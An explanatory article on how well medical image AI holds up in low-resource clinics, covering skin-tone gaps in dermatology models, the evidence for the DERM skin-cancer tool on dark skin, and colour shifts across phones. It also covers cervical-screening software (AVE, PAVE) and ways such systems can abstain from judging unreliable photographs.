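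The cancer model's numbers therefore contained little information for telling one rash from another, and better labels would not have fixed that. A model that had never specialised in skin did better. Kunwor's team suggests that training on moles alone discards the details that distinguish eczema from ringworm.

This also affects how easily a clinic could adapt a model to local diseases. With only ten labelled examples per category, or 70 images in all, DermLIP reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41 and MONET 0.39, slightly higher than when the classifier trained on all the available examples. The cancer model stayed at 0.19. The DermLIP and MONET results are encouraging for small clinics, because a visiting dermatologist could label 70 photographs. But even at 0.41, a model gets 59% of images wrong, averaged across categories.

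The conclusion that disease matters more than skin tone is convincing only for the cancer model. For the other three models, the drop in score on SCIN (0.16 to 0.18) is about as large as the tone gap (0.10 to 0.18), and for DINOv3 the tone gap is larger. The scores are also on different scales, since guessing scores 0.5 on DDI and 0.14 on SCIN. If both are rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, the cancer model drops by 0.49 and has a tone gap of 0.28, while DermLIP has the same tone gap but drops by only 0.20.

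However, the method probably exaggerates the tone gaps. The difference between the best and worst groups can never be negative, so random variation pushes it up. Each tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. If a model were right about two-thirds of the time in every group, three groups of 65 images would still show an average gap of about 0.10 by chance. The true effect of tone could be close to zero or as large as the upper ends of the intervals, which are between 0.20 and 0.31.

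The fall on SCIN may also be partly due to the camera. The familiar images came from dermoscopes and the SCIN photographs came from members of the public, so the type of image changed along with the disease. All the DDI and SCIN images come from the United States, and Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that they can only infer what would happen in a poorer country.

Software trained only on skin cancer will probably do badly at sorting general skin complaints, whatever the patients' skin tone. Adding photographs of cancer on dark skin to its training data would not solve that problem.

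### Evidence that tone still matters

Nijjer's team tested SkinGPT-4, a language model that can interpret skin images, on 300 SCIN cases covering six diseases. They chose diseases that were equally represented across skin tones, so differences in disease mix should not explain the results. They report weaker performance on darker tones, with a difference of 0.10 in diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin. But if the cases were spread evenly over the six skin types, 0.10 would be only five patients out of 50. At most three dermatologists judged the answers.

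If one diagnosis appears more often on light skin in the training images, a model can learn to treat the healthy skin around a lesion as evidence for that diagnosis. Attia and Mukherjee tested for this by separating tone from disease more directly. They left each lesion as it was and repainted the surrounding skin in a different tone. The disease was identical in both pictures, so any change in the model's answer had to come from the surrounding skin.

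Ordinary classifiers made this kind of error. Training on repainted images reduced these errors almost fourfold without lowering accuracy. Other replacement backgrounds also helped, which suggests that the underlying problem is that classifiers rely on the background in general, and skin tone is one example. The experiment doesn't capture the whole problem, because real lesions themselves look different on dark skin.

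### Why "no cancers missed" is weak evidence

Researchers have hardly tested DERM on dark skin. None of the participants in the DERM-003 study had black skin, and only 1% of those in DERM-005 did, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*. DERM-003 included some people with skin types V and VI, but none of them had skin cancer, as Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023) report in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology to identify Non-Melanoma*. The study therefore could not measure DERM's sensitivity in this group.

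Skin cancer is rare among people with dark skin, which makes such data hard to collect. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people. NICE later considered company data in which DERM had missed no cancers on skin types V and VI. Skin Analytics says that the software has correctly identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed on these skin types since 2020. The company does not say how many cancers there were, so the strength of this evidence is unclear.

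If the software misses a share *m* of cancers, the probability that it misses none of *n* cancers is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still reasonably compatible with missing none is the one that would give that result 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *m*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives a value of *m* close to 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cancers tested, none missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
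|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* gives DERM's results for 9,742 cancers between December 2023 and November 2025, but does not break them down by skin type. If 0.5% of these cancers were on dark skin, there would be about 49. A perfect record on 49 cancers is compatible with a miss rate of up to 6%, while DERM misses about 2% of cancers overall. The software could miss cancers on dark skin at three times its overall rate and still, by luck, have caught all 49. Under the same assumption, there would be nine melanomas on dark skin, and a perfect record on those would be compatible with a miss rate of almost 30%.

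Nobody can yet tell whether DERM is less accurate on dark skin, though none of this evidence suggests that it is. Because of this uncertainty, NICE requires a second read for black or brown skin, which it defines as types V and VI, during the three years of its conditional recommendation. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging* (2025) lists accuracy in this group as one of the essential gaps that the company must fill before DERM can get a full recommendation. Three years may be too short, because at 49 cancers every two years it would take about four years to reach 100, and a single missed cancer would raise the number needed.

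Skin Analytics calls NICE's position "cautious but understandable". The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says its platform can automatically identify patients with skin types V and VI whom DERM would otherwise discharge. It also says NICE's conditions are guidance, which hospitals can consider locally.

### How to measure skin tone

NICE's condition works only if somebody records the patient's skin type correctly. If a nurse enters type IV for a patient with type V skin, DERM can discharge that patient without review.

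The Fitzpatrick scale is an imprecise measure of skin colour because it was designed to describe how skin burns and tans in the sun. People with the same skin colour can tan differently, and two nurses can classify the same patient differently. When researchers assign labels from photographs, the labels also depend on the camera and the light. These errors tend to hide differences in accuracy because they put light-skinned and dark-skinned patients in the same group. They could explain some of the inconsistency in the DDI results.

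A spectrophotometer avoids the human judgement. The device shines light on the skin and measures how much of it bounces back at each wavelength. Clinical experts told NICE that this is a more accurate way to measure melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark. Researchers often convert the reading into a single number, the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan[(*L*\* − 50) ÷ *b*\*] × 180 ÷ π

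Here *L*\* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and *b*\* is how yellow the skin is. At a *b*\* of 15, an *L*\* of 65 gives an ITA of 45° and an *L*\* of 35 gives an ITA of −45°. Researchers have usually counted skin below −30° as dark. The podcast episode *Characterizing skin pigment in research cohorts* describes a study that found this category too narrow for the range of dark skin worldwide. The study's researchers advise combining measurements with visual scales and not using race as a substitute, because skin colour varies widely within racial groups.

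Clinics need a quicker method, and few have a spectrophotometer. In March 2026 NICE revised its text on spectrophotometry "in line with feedback on clinical practice", according to its *Update information*. In its current plan, NICE asks for the Fitzpatrick type or another validated scale. That is probably good enough for deciding who gets a second read, if staff also send borderline patients for review. Researchers studying whether accuracy differs by skin tone have more reason to use a spectrophotometer, because mislabelling patients' skin tone could hide a difference.

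### Where most patients have dark skin

In England the second-read condition affects few patients, because only 6–8% of the cases DERM assesses involve type V or VI skin. In Guinea, where most of the PASSION patients had type VI, the same condition would send most of the people DERM clears to a human reviewer, and unreviewed use would almost disappear. A clinic with no dermatologist would have to drop the condition or do without the software, and English data would be little help in choosing.

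Collecting the missing evidence locally would also be slow. At the illustrative prevalence of 0.5% used earlier, researchers would have to examine about 20,000 people to find 100 with skin cancer. They would also need to biopsy the suspicious lesions and follow up everyone else.

Even good results on darker skin would not cover lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM does not assess. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely than white people to have lesions there, and these carry a higher risk of cancer, according to NICE's *Equality impact assessment*. Patients with these lesions need a clinician in any case.

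The outlook is better for common diseases. PASSION includes 471 patients with scabies and 579 with fungal infections, almost all of whom have medium to dark skin. If a triage tool flagged every one of 300 such scabies patients, its miss rate for scabies would be at most about 1%. A developer could properly test a tool for scabies or ringworm on dark skin within a few years, at clinics like the ones that would use it, but no classifier described here is accurate enough to pass yet. Images from other regions are also becoming available, such as those in DermaCon-IN, a 2025 collection from Indian patients with skin disorders.

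## What happens when the camera or the light changes?

A model trained on the right diseases and skin tones can still fail because a clinic uses a different phone. In research on cervical screening, software that worked on images from specialist cameras did little better than guessing on images from a cheap Samsung phone.

### How a phone makes a picture

A phone produces the image file that reaches the triage software through a long calculation on the light its sensor measures. Manufacturers each design this calculation differently, with the aim of producing pictures that people like.

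| Step | What the phone does | What can go wrong for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Measures light at millions of points, each behind a red, green or blue filter | Filters differ between phones, so the same skin gives different numbers |
| White balance | Estimates the colour of the room's light and rescales the colours to cancel it | A red blanket or a green wall can upset the estimate and tint the skin |
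| Tone adjustment | Brightens shadows and tones down highlights | The contrast between a lesion and the skin around it changes |
| Noise removal and sharpening | Smooths away grain, then exaggerates edges | Fine scale or tiny blood vessels disappear, or a blurred mole gets a crisp border |
| Compression | Discards fine detail, especially in colour, to make the file smaller | Faint colour differences blur and blocky patterns appear |

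A software update can change every step except the sensor. The phone and camera app still look the same to the health worker, and the file format stays the same, so nothing signals the change to the worker or the triage software. Replacing a broken phone can change all five steps. Many phones also process pictures differently from one to the next, for example by merging several exposures when the room is dark.

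A clinician who sees that a white sheet looks orange in a photograph can allow for the lamp's orange light. When no one reviews the photograph, the software has to make any correction.

*Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology* (Kang and Kim, 2025) compared the colour of five areas of the face in 965 people in Korea, each photographed with a professional camera, a tablet and a phone. The average yellowness (*b*\*) was 29 with the professional camera and 14 to 15 with the phone and tablet. The average redness (*a*\*) was 18 with the professional camera and about 10 with the other two.

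The light differed too, because the professional camera stood in a measurement room with its own lighting, while the phone and the tablet were in a waiting room with ordinary ceiling lights. But colours also differed between the phone and the tablet, by an average of 7.4 on a scale where people start to notice a difference at about 2.3. Changing the device can therefore shift colours a great deal even in the same room.

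These shifts also affect measured skin tone. The individual typology angle (ITA), calculated from the average readings, is about 27° for the professional camera, 36° for the phone and 12° for the tablet. The average face therefore looked lighter on the phone and darker on the tablet than on the professional camera.

### Correcting the colour with a grey card

A grey card reflects red, green and blue light equally, so any tint in its picture comes from the lamp or the camera. Suppose a health worker photographs a grey card next to a patient's skin under a yellowish lamp. The card's pixels should be (200, 200, 200) for red, green and blue, but the camera records (220, 200, 160). To remove the tint, the software divides the correct value by the recorded one for each colour, then multiplies every pixel in the photograph by the resulting factors.

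| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card should read | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Card reads | 220 | 200 | 160 |
| Factor | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Skin pixel before correction | 180 | 130 | 80 |
| Skin pixel after correction | 164 | 130 | 100 |

The lamp had removed a fifth of the blue. If the numbers are treated as standard linear colour values on a scale of 0 to 255, the correction lowers the skin's yellowness from about 23 to 13 and raises its individual typology angle (ITA), a measure of skin tone, by about 13°, while its lightness hardly changes.

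The method assumes that pixel values are linear, meaning proportional to the amount of light. In an ordinary phone photograph they are not, because tone adjustment has changed bright and dark areas by different amounts, so a factor measured on a bright card may be wrong for darker skin. Software can undo the standard coding of an image file, but it usually cannot undo a manufacturer's own adjustments, which may differ from one picture to the next.

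A card also has to be in the same light as the skin. If daylight from a window falls on the card while a lamp lights the patient, the correction adds an error. Glossy cards are also a problem because they reflect the lamp itself. *A Mobile Application for Direct Light Compensation*, a study of judging fruit ripeness from phone pictures, found errors remaining after correction and attributed them partly to such reflections.

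Three factors cannot fully correct for a different sensor, because its filters mix the colours differently. Kang and Kim therefore used a fuller correction, in which each corrected colour is a weighted sum of all three recorded colours plus a constant:

corrected colour = **A** × recorded colour + **b**

Here **A** is a table of nine weights and **b** is a set of three constants. The phone and the tablet each have their own values, calculated by matching their pictures to those from the professional camera. This correction reduced the average colour difference from the professional camera from 10.6 to 4.1 for the phone and from 13.3 to 3.5 for the tablet. Using a separate correction for each area of the face reduced the differences to 2.7 and 2.2, still above the study's limit of 2.0 for clinical acceptability.

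Even then, 28% of the phone's readings and 20% of the tablet's fell into a different skin-tone category from the professional camera's, almost always a neighbouring one. A service that used phone readings to decide which patients have skin dark enough to need a second read would misclassify many patients near the cutoff.

The study included only Korean faces with healthy skin, so it doesn't show how well the correction works on dark skin or on a rash. Kang and Kim also did not test it in a room with different lighting. A correction fitted to healthy skin could also make diagnosis less reliable, because it may shift unusual colours towards healthy ones, and an unusual colour may be the only sign of disease.

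### When colour is the sign of disease

A colour error in a photograph of a mole still leaves the mole's shape and border as evidence. Assessing newborn jaundice or anaemia from a photograph depends much more on colour alone.

Jaundice comes from bilirubin, a yellow pigment that builds up in the blood and skin. It affects more than half of newborns in their first two or three days, and about 1 million a year develop a severe form that can permanently damage the brain, according to *Validation of a Mobile Health Device for Neonatal Jaundice Screening*, a study from a low-resource setting in Mexico. The definitive test needs a blood sample and a laboratory. A meter that measures bilirubin through the skin costs $3,000 to $6,000, so health workers often judge by eye, which is unreliable.

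Bilirubin absorbs blue light, so a phone test looks for skin that reflects too little blue. The lamp in the grey-card example also reduced the blue in the photo, and an uncorrected test could mistake that for jaundice. A bluish lamp would be more dangerous, because it could hide the yellow of a baby who needs treatment. Melanin also absorbs blue light, so a test has to distinguish its effect from that of bilirubin. Some tests photograph the white of the eye instead, because it contains little melanin.

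Researchers have tested phone apps for jaundice in several countries. Ngeow, Moosa and colleagues (2024) tested one in Singapore (*Development and Validation of a Smartphone Application for Neonatal Jaundice Screening*). In China, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their own app with both the blood test and a skin meter (*Agreement and diagnostic performance of a smartphone-based bilirubin assessment tool*). An African clinic would need the same comparison with the blood test for babies with dark skin, using the clinic's own phones and lighting.

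Anaemia makes patients look pale because their blood has too little haemoglobin, the red pigment that carries oxygen. Phone tests usually look at the inside of the lower eyelid or at the nail beds, where melanin interferes less. The phone and tablet in the Korean study recorded over 40% less redness than the professional camera from the same healthy faces, so a threshold set with the professional camera could make healthy people look anaemic on the phone. The reverse would be worse, because a threshold set on a phone with dull colours could miss anaemia in photographs from a phone with vivid colours.

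A test that relies on faint colour signals can perform very badly. *Skin tone and diagnostic equity in contactless blood pressure screening* (Dasa and Davies, 2026) tested an app that estimates blood pressure from the tiny changes in facial colour with each heartbeat. The study compared the app with an ordinary arm cuff in 306 adults with skin types V and VI at three hospitals in Nigeria. Only 249 people got a usable reading. The app flagged 4% of those with high systolic pressure (the upper number), and none of those with type VI skin. Its specificity was 99% because it classed almost everyone's pressure as normal.

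The odds of a failed reading were about five times as high for people with type VI skin as for those with type V. The study had no lighter-skinned group, so the app might do badly on everyone. Slow internet connections were also associated with failed readings. Still, over 90% of staff and 70% of patients rated the app favourably, so a clinic could not rely on its staff's impressions to detect a useless test.

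### Automated visual evaluation of the cervix

About 300,000 people die of cervical cancer each year, roughly 90% of them in poorer settings. Human papillomavirus (HPV) is the main cause. WHO recommends screening with an HPV test, but most infections never lead to cancer, so clinics need a way to decide which women who test positive to treat. Nurses often wipe the cervix with dilute acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and look for patches that turn white. This method is cheap, but its accuracy is mediocre even when experts do it.

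Automated visual evaluation (AVE) is software that sorts photographs of the cervix into three categories: normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer. Its developers assembled 17,013 images from 9,462 women in studies in Costa Rica, the United States and Europe, taken with a specialist cervical camera and digital single-lens reflex cameras. In *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024) then tested the model on 1,669 images of 580 women in Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand, all taken with the Samsung Galaxy J8, an inexpensive phone.

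The table shows the results as AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Normal against the rest | Precancer or cancer against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| New images from familiar cameras | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| J8 images, no retraining | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| J8 images from Bolivia, after retraining on J8 images from the other five countries | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Without retraining, the model classified no J8 images as normal. A clinic that referred everyone with an abnormal or indeterminate result would have referred every woman. The test would have been useless, but somebody would have noticed the problem. Another camera might shift the scores toward normal, and the software would then send home women with precancer.

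The difference in megapixels probably mattered little, because the software shrinks every image to 256 by 256 pixels before analysing it. Colour, contrast, lighting and framing are more likely causes, though the study did not test them separately.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the change of device reduced the model's performance more than the change of country did. When they plotted the numbers that the model calculates from each image, the J8 images clustered separately from the older ones, while J8 images from different countries overlapped.

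The evidence about the device is strong, but the evidence that a change of country does little harm is weaker. The Bolivian test included only 88 women, 15 of them with precancer or cancer, and the retrained model was not much better at recognising normal images than the original had been on all the J8 images. It made extreme errors (calling precancer or cancer normal, or the reverse) for 9.1% of the women, compared with 3.7% on familiar cameras. A cleaner test would have used one of the original cameras in a new country, without retraining the model.

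### How many new images does it take?

The team next added J8 images to the training data in small steps and tested each retrained model on the same 230 women. For every woman with precancer or cancer, they added two women with normal images and two with indeterminate ones.

| Women with precancer or cancer added | All women added | Extreme errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65 | 7.8% | 65.7% |
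| 21 | 105 | 4.4% | 51.3% |
| 26 | 130 | 4.8% | 46.1% |
| 50 | 250 | 11.3% | 39.1% |
| 70 | 350 | 6.0% | 27.8% |

The preprint of the same title (Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues, 2023) highlights a rate of 4.0% after adding "26" individuals. The 26 are only the women with precancer or cancer, so the retraining included about 130 women in all. The 4.0% comes from a separate analysis that compared four model designs. For the step-by-step retraining in the table, the preprint gives 4.8% at this point, the same as the published version.

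Total errors fell fairly steadily as the team added women, but extreme errors fluctuated without a clear trend. The table gives no evidence that the model becomes safe at 26 women. At that point it still put nearly half of the women in the wrong category, usually the neighbouring one.

When no one reviews the result, the most important error is calling a diseased cervix normal. In the preprint, the retrained model did this for 8.3% of women with precancer or cancer, or about one in 12. The overall rate of 4.0% is lower because it also includes women without disease, few of whom the model put in the worst category.

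The test may also overstate how well the retrained models detect disease. Of the 219 J8 women with precancer or cancer, 154 came from Brazil, and Brazil contributed no women without either condition. A model could therefore score well by detecting something else about the Brazilian images, such as the lamp. The overlap between countries in the team's plot is evidence against this, but the team made that plot with the original model, before it was trained on any J8 images.

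*Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* (Parham, Egemen and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem with the J8 and a similar remedy. AVE's performance on J8 images was close to random until the researchers retrained it. Adding images from 20 women per category was not enough, but 40 per category, or 120 in total, worked reasonably well.

The team then tested the retrained model on other women at the same clinics. It classified 4 of the 53 women with severe precancer or cancer as normal (7.5%), close to the rate in the preprint. All four had HPV16, the type most likely to cause cancer. Of the 27 women with HPV16 whose photographs AVE classified as normal, six had precancer or cancer, so a clinic could not safely send such women home based on the photograph alone.

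Training on phone images from the start also seems to work. In *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images*, Hu describes a version of AVE trained and tested on pictures from low-cost phones in a study of 8,204 women at eight Zambian health facilities. Its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 86%, compared with 66% and 87% for nurses using acetic acid in a WHO analysis. But the study took biopsies only from women with visible white patches, so it would have missed any disease that neither the nurse nor the software could see. The test images also came from the same clinics as the training images.

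### Two photographs of the same woman

If two pictures taken a minute apart give different results, at least one of them is wrong. AVE's developers therefore designed it to be consistent. It calculates a probability for each category and combines them into a severity score:

score = 0 × P(normal) + 1 × P(indeterminate) + 2 × P(precancer or cancer)

The software judges each image several times with random parts of the network switched off, then averages the results, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The middle category helps as well, because a borderline image no longer has to jump between "normal" and "precancer". In the preprint, these two changes reduced the spread between scores from repeat photographs from 0.75 to 0.41, on the scale of 0 to 2. (The measure of spread is the 95% limits of agreement, which cover about 95% of the differences.)

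In Zambia, the retrained model gave the same result for two photographs of the same woman 79% of the time. For 23 of 920 women (2.5%), it classified one photograph as "normal" and the other as "precancer or cancer". The same nurse had taken both pictures with the same phone during the same visit, so small changes in angle, focus or light can evidently reverse the result.

The software can give consistent results that are wrong. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, the spread between repeat photographs was 0.36 on the J8 without retraining, only moderately worse than the 0.24 on familiar cameras, even though the model's judgements on the J8 were close to guesswork. Taking a second picture can therefore help detect an unlucky first one, but not a phone that the model doesn't work well with.

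### What PAVE found

The HPV-Automated Visual Evaluation study, or PAVE, gave every site the same dedicated portable camera, called IRIS. It also added an HPV test before the photograph, for which women take their own vaginal sample. Only those who test positive need a photograph, and the programme combines their HPV type with AVE's category to estimate their risk of severe precancer or cancer.

*Initial evaluation of a new cervical screening strategy combining human papillomavirus genotyping* (Befano and Kalpathy-Cramer, 2025) reported the first results, from 1,832 HPV-positive women in nine countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. It showed that HPV type and AVE each helped to predict disease. In June 2026, *Novel screening and triage approach to detect cervical precancer* (DeSanjosé, 2026) reported on a much larger group. The study had enrolled 50,450 women aged 25 to 49, of whom 7,535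 were HPV-positive and had complete data.

| HPV-positive women | Risk of severe precancer or cancer |
|---|---|
| Lowest-risk HPV types, AVE normal | 1.8% |
| All women without HIV or with unknown status | 5.9% |
| All women with HIV | 12.2% |
| HPV16 and HIV, AVE severe | 42.6% |

The combination of AVE and the HPV test sorts women well, and the evidence comes from the kind of places where clinics would use it. This makes PAVE more relevant to a clinic with few specialists than almost any of the skin studies. However, the results don't show how well AVE would work without the HPV test, or how many women with severe precancer AVE classified as normal.

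Even in the lowest-risk group, about one in 55 women had severe precancer or cancer. Precancer usually takes years to become cancer, so whether a clinic could send these women home would depend on how reliably it could call them back. PAVE has not yet tested this unreviewed use. In this phase, clinicians treated women according to local practice and did not see AVE's results.

### Brightness, blur, angle and compression

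Researchers can test one fault at a time by altering copies of the same photograph, for example by darkening each copy a little more than the last and recording when the software's answer changes. The disease stays the same, so any change in the answer comes from the alteration. The method is cheap, and a developer could repeat it for each new phone. It can miss faults that occur together. In a dim room, for example, a phone may use a longer exposure, which blurs the image and then triggers heavier smoothing.

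In Kang and Kim's study, the professional camera photographed each face from seven directions. Its skin-colour measures agreed well across these angles, with reliability scores of 0.86 to 0.94 out of 1, but chin colour varied more than forehead colour. A curved surface catches the light differently as the camera moves, so a lesion on the nose or a knuckle may be harder to photograph consistently than one on the back.

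In cervical screening, angle also matters because a sharp picture can miss the disease if it cuts off part of the zone where precancer develops. *Ensemble Deep Learning for Cervix Image Selection toward Improving Reliability* lists a view of this whole zone among AVE's requirements, along with sharp focus, good light, and no shadows.

In *DermAI*, a team in Brazil (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone app that helps health workers take better pictures. The app shows the user where to place the lesion and specifies a distance of about 5 cm. A small model, trained on photographs with artificial faults, then checks the picture for blur, poor exposure and compression damage, and prompts the user to take another if necessary.

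The team also measured how much such checks help a classifier. They trained several standard models to recognise six kinds of skin lesion from a public collection of Brazilian phone photographs, then tested them on pictures taken with DermAI at a public hospital in Pernambuco.

| Training images | Average accuracy on the hospital's images |
|---|---|
| Public collection | 0.50 |
| Public collection, poor images removed | 0.52 |
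| Hospital's own images | 0.80 |
| Hospital's images and the filtered public collection | 0.85 |

Removing poor images from the training data helped a little, but adding local images helped far more. Both collections were taken with phones in Brazil, so training a model on Brazilian phone photographs did not guarantee that it would work in another Brazilian hospital. Differences in patients and in how doctors labelled the images may also have contributed to the gap in performance.

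The 0.80 may be too high. The hospital's 3,401 images show only 200 lesions, an average of 17 images each. If images of the same lesion appeared in both the training and the test data, the models could have recognised the lesion without learning much about the disease.

### Which remedies work?

Using only one camera is the simplest remedy and has the most support. IDx-DR's trial used a single approved retinal camera, and Skin Analytics limits DERM Zero, its smartphone version of DERM, to a list of approved phones. According to *Bringing Cervical Cancer Screening Closer to Women*, the Smart Scope CX, a portable cervical camera from India, comes with its own tablet and software trained on more than 375,000 images from Smart Scope cameras. Its sensitivity was 86.7% among 40 women who had a biopsy, but only about 15 of them had the disease.

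A dedicated camera costs more than a phone the clinic already owns and leaves the clinic dependent on one manufacturer for repairs. Using a single phone model is cheaper, but phone models don't stay on sale for long. Samsung launched the Galaxy J8 in 2018 and no longer makes it, so a programme that retrained AVE for that phone would by now need to retrain it for another. A programme that uses a single phone model also needs to control software updates.

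Colour cards are cheap and worth using where colour is the main sign, if the card is matt and lies next to the skin. They don't correct blur, framing or sharpening. Guided capture corrects some of those faults and suits newly trained staff, but the AI can still give the wrong answer for a sharp, well-lit picture from a phone model unfamiliar to it.

Local retraining has produced the largest measured improvements and needs few patients, but finding those patients is harder. In PAVE, 27% of women without HIV or with unknown status tested positive for HPV, and 5.9% of those had severe precancer or cancer, which is about 1.6% of everyone screened. At that rate, a programme would have to screen roughly 1,600 women to find 26 with the disease, and a laboratory would have to confirm each case.

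Checking that the retrained model is safe takes more women than retraining it. By the rule of three, a model that misses none of 60 women with the disease could still have a miss rate of 5%. Finding those 60 would mean screening about 3,800 women, none of whom could be in the retraining data. A small clinic could not do this every time it replaced a phone, but a national programme that bought the same phone for hundreds of clinics could do it once for all of them.

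## Can the system tell when it should not judge a photograph?

A clinic that cannot retest its software for every new phone would be safer if the software could identify photographs it is likely to misjudge. The software could then ask for another photograph or refer the person instead of judging the image, which developers call abstention.

A system should abstain when a photograph is too blurred or dark to read, when it shows a condition outside the model's list, or when it is clear and shows a familiar condition but could fit two diagnoses. Taking another photograph often fixes blur, but it doesn't help a patient with leprosy if the software only covers moles. Each problem needs its own check, and a product with one of these checks may lack the others.

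### Is the image readable?

A quality classifier, like the one Bezerra and colleagues built for DermAI, assesses the quality of the photograph rather than the disease. It is trained on photographs with artificial faults, then scores each new photograph from 0 to 1 for each fault. The app asks for another picture if any score fails to meet a cut-off.

The cut-off is hard to choose because experts disagree about what is readable. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of eye screening in practice, describes one study in which the software classed 36% of images as unreadable and the ophthalmologist 16%. In other studies, 3% to 24% of images were unreadable.

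Some systems check image quality but give a result even when the image fails. A phone-based retinal system in Dominica prompts the user to retake a poor picture but grades every image regardless of quality (*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*). In *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, clinicians could not read the images of eight people. The software flagged six of these as poor quality but still gave a result for them, and the study advises referring anybody whose image fails the check. A busy health worker might miss a quality warning next to a "no disease" result that a clinician would notice, so when no clinician reviews the output, a failed check should block the result.

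### Is the condition on the model's list?

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) studied skin cases that Google had collected from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. The 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases. The other 20% were spread over 199 conditions, some with a single case. An ordinary classifier trained only on the 26 common conditions would misdiagnose every patient who had one of the other 199.

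One way to detect unfamiliar images is to measure how far they are from familiar ones. The developer converts each training image into a list of numbers, then records the average list and how the numbers vary together. For a new image, the software calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √[(**z** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**z** − **μ**)]

Here **z** is the new image's list of numbers, **μ** is the average and **Σ** is a table of how the numbers vary together. Dividing by this variation gives an unusual value more weight if familiar images rarely differ in that respect.

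*AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to chest X-rays from a US collection. The cut-off is the 95th percentile of the reference images' distances, so it flags 5% of familiar images by design. The system accepts a result immediately only if the distance is below the cut-off and the classifier's confidence is high. Otherwise it runs further checks, such as slightly altering the image to see whether the answer changes, or taking a vote among four models. Cases that remain unresolved go to a human reader, who would be absent if nobody reviewed the results.

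Another way to detect unfamiliar conditions is to train the model on some rare ones labeled "none of these". Guha Roy's team gave each rare condition in the training data its own "none of these" label, then tested the model on rare conditions it had never seen. The model detected them better than the leading methods that also used rare conditions in training.

Detectors are still poor at recognizing skin conditions the model was not trained on. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a detector on Skin40, a set of skin disease images. When set to accept 95% of images of familiar conditions, it also accepted 74% of images of unfamiliar ones. If a clinic used such a detector for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom had conditions outside the model's list, as in the Google data, the system would abstain on 52 of those 200 and on 40 of the other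 800. The remaining 148 patients with unlisted conditions would get a wrong diagnosis.

A detector can also detect one kind of unusual image and miss a similar one. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), Anthony, Liang and colleagues at Oxford trained classifiers on skin images without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detection methods on images that had them. Most methods did better when the ink or chart was similar in colour to a skin lesion. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Digitally recolouring the charts confirmed that colour mattered.

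The team attributes this to the formula, which discounts features that already vary a lot among familiar images, including those that ink colour affects. A developer who tests a detector on a few kinds of unfamiliar image therefore learns little about how it will handle other kinds.

### Is the model confident enough?

A confidence cut-off is the simplest check. The model gives each diagnosis a probability, and the system abstains if the highest one is below, say, 0.80. Raising the cut-off usually reduces errors among the patients the system still assesses, but it also makes the system abstain more often.

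This can work for borderline cases of familiar diseases. It is less reliable for unfamiliar ones, because neural networks often give high probabilities to images unlike any in their training data. (The next section covers calibration, which is whether these probabilities match reality.)

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes a way to use labelled cases to choose the cut-off so that accuracy among accepted images probably reaches a chosen level. The method needs many cases, and its guarantee weakens if the system rejects so many images that few accepted ones are left to measure. Accuracy is also a poor target for triage where disease is rare, because a system that clears everybody would meet it. A developer should separately check how many of the people the system clears have cancer.

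### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses, with a promise about how often the set will include the right one. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, set out the standard method. With 100 calibration cases and a 10% error target, it works like this:

1. Run the model on 100 patients whose diagnoses are known and whose images it did not see in training.
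2. Give each patient a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The position of the cut-off is (100 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90.9, rounded up, so the cut-off is the 91st smallest score.
4. For a new patient, calculate 1 minus the probability of each possible diagnosis, and keep every diagnosis for which this is no higher than the cut-off.

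If the 91st score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A patient with probabilities of 0.55 for eczema, 0.30 for ringworm, 0.10 for psoriasis and 0.05 for scabies would get the set "eczema or ringworm".

The method works because the score of a new patient from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101 scores. The chance that the correct diagnosis scores at or below the 91st is therefore 91 in 101, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces longer sets.

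The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration groups a clinic might have drawn. With any one group of 100, the true figure (called coverage) could easily be from about 84% to 95%.

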